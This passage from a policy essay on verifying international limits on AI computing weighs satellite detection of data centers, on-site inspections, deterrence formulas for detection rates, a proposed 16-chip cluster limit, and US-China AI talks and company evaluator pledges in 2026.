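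The internal documents from these negotiations are strong evidence that officials worried about the trade-off, but weaker evidence that it decided the outcome, because other things changed too, including the Soviet leadership before the INF Treaty. In a later book, Vaynman puts more weight on domestic politics, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make rivals more willing to sign.

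Satellite observation of waste heat and cooling equipment is at the closed end of this scale. The owner doesn't let anyone in, so monitoring exposes nothing that a rival couldn't already see. Refusing to sign a treaty doesn't protect the owner from an attack that these images could guide, because the rival has them either way.

A gigawatt campus, like a battleship, takes a year or more to build in the open, and a rival can estimate its size from above. Two states could probably agree to limit the number or power of such campuses and check the limit by satellite, with a generous margin for error. Limits on what the computers do would be harder to check, because the owner can switch chips from serving customers to training a model without changing anything outside. A cluster of a few hundred chips would be hard to find, because it is small enough to put almost anywhere.

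To check what chips are computing, inspectors have to enter the data center, where they might learn how a company trains its models, which customers it serves and how to sabotage the cooling. The risk is greater if the armed forces rent computers in the same building. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning suggests that states would accept inspections more readily at sites with only civilian customers, so keeping military computing elsewhere could make an agreement easier to reach.

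A treaty can also make data centers easier to monitor from outside, without letting inspectors in. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying the START agreements on nuclear weapons, in which each side promised to exchange data and not to interfere with the other's satellites. For data centers, the parties could promise not to cover cooling equipment. That promise would be easy to keep in peacetime, but the drone attacks of 2026 have given owners a reason to put nets over the equipment.

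### How much detection an agreement needs

Monitoring doesn't have to catch every violation. It has to make cheating a bad bet. The arithmetic is the same as for deterrence by sabotage, with the chance of being caught, *p*, in place of the chance that sabotage succeeds. If *L* is the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating successfully, a state that looks only at the average outcome will keep the agreement if

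p × L > (1 − p) × G

For the penalty to deter, monitors need a detection chance above 50 percent if the gain equals the penalty, and above 75 percent if the gain is three times the penalty. A careful owner in the earlier invented example had a 32 percent chance of exposure, so the penalty would have to be more than twice the gain. A penalty that large might be possible when the gain is a modest advantage in computing power, but hardly when a state expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world.

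False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish states that comply. If honest states face a 10 percent chance of being falsely accused and cheating states face a 50 percent chance of being caught, cheating raises the chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points. Assuming a state that is caught also loses what it gained by cheating, the penalty must be at least 1.25 times that gain to deter it. Without false alarms, a penalty equal to the gain would be enough.

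This simple condition treats cheating as a single bet. Coe and Vaynman's version includes the speed of the secret project, since a cheat who succeeds quickly may finish before anyone notices. Leaving out a small correction for the lower value of future benefits, an agreement can deter cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the project succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it during that period if it hasn't succeeded. *G* is now the value of success compared with being punished, *k* is the cost of the project, and *S* is what the two sides save from the agreement. *S* limits the penalty because a state can't offer its rival more for complying than the agreement saves them both, so it can't threaten to take away more than that.

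Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 2, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.1. If the project has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, monitors need a detection chance of

[0.1 + 0.9τ] × 2 ≥ 0.9, so τ ≥ 39%

If its chance of success is 20 percent, they need 94 percent. Doubling the project's speed makes an easy monitoring task almost impossible.

Satellites can probably detect an undisguised site of 100 MW or more reliably enough to meet even the higher standard, but they would fall far short of the lower standard for a hidden site of a few megawatts. Better chips and training methods would make secret projects smaller and faster, so monitors would need a higher chance of detection while their actual chance fell.

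### A limit of sixteen chips

Some proposed rules apply to clusters far too small for any satellite to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The treaty would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

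At the earlier estimate of 1.2 kW for an H100 and its surrounding equipment, such a cluster draws

16 × 1.2 kW ≈ 19 kW

or as much as 16 average American homes. One rooftop air conditioner of the kind that shops use could remove the heat. If the cluster released its heat as densely as the 10 MW site described earlier, it would cover about four square metres and warm a Landsat pixel by 0.004 °C at best, far less than the sensor's 3 °C error.

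The table compares this limit with the sizes that satellites can find. The last column is calculated for chips running at a third of their peak rate.

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster allowed without monitoring | 16 | 19 kW | 3 years |
| Detection floor for undisguised sites | 10,000 | About 10 MW | 42 hours |
| Large hidden site | 100,000 | About 100 MW | 4 hours |

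The last column suggests why the limit has to be so low. A cluster of 16 chips would have to run continuously for three years to reach the banned size, which gives inspectors time to find it, but a cluster of 48 could reach it in a year. Someone who relied on satellites could miss sites about 500 times as large as the limit.

Registration closes most of this gap, because inspectors can check declared chips against manufacturers' records and treat any undeclared cluster above the limit as a violation in itself. Scher and colleagues would add whistleblowers, intelligence work, power consumption monitoring, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites that a party suspects.

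At monitored sites, the plan would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Devices built into the chips might later take over some of the inspectors' work. The plan would also restrict research on better algorithms. Because this research uses little power and gives off no distinctive heat, the plan relies on interviews and informants to detect it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make this easier.

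In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would be an extremely open agreement, and the history of arms control suggests that rivals would refuse it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will. Their best reply is that states would accept more intrusion if they believed that superintelligence might kill everyone. The formula supports this, because a shared fear makes *S* very large and leaves less to gain from cheating. But the argument fails if one government thinks that the danger is exaggerated and that the other side's inspectors are spies.

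One compromise, similar to the INF sensor, is a power meter for the whole building that could report only whether a large training run was under way. Researchers have so far tested this only in simulation. It would reveal much less than an inspector walking between the cabinets, but it would not detect undeclared clusters.

### Talks and pledges in 2026

The American and Chinese leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University. The two governments had held one such meeting before, in Geneva in May 2024. In her essay, Xiao Qian recommends joint discussions of safety testing and channels for communicating about serious AI incidents, neither of which would require one country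 to look inside the other's data centers.

Sun Chenghao writes in the same collection that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities will be hard to achieve in the near term, and that problems of verification and trust complicate the talks. Although he is not writing about data centers, a government that regarded its largest AI sites as strategic would probably guard them the same way.

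In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A monitor who had found a suspicious site could use such a channel to ask about it, though not to count chips. An evasive answer would be some evidence for the suspicion, and a convincing one might prevent a dangerous mistake.

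*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow AI development also published in September, came closer to proposing inspection. In it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, along with industry coordination and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators inside a company could see what its computers were doing, which satellites cannot. But these were voluntary promises by two American companies, and a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on evaluators China had no part in choosing.
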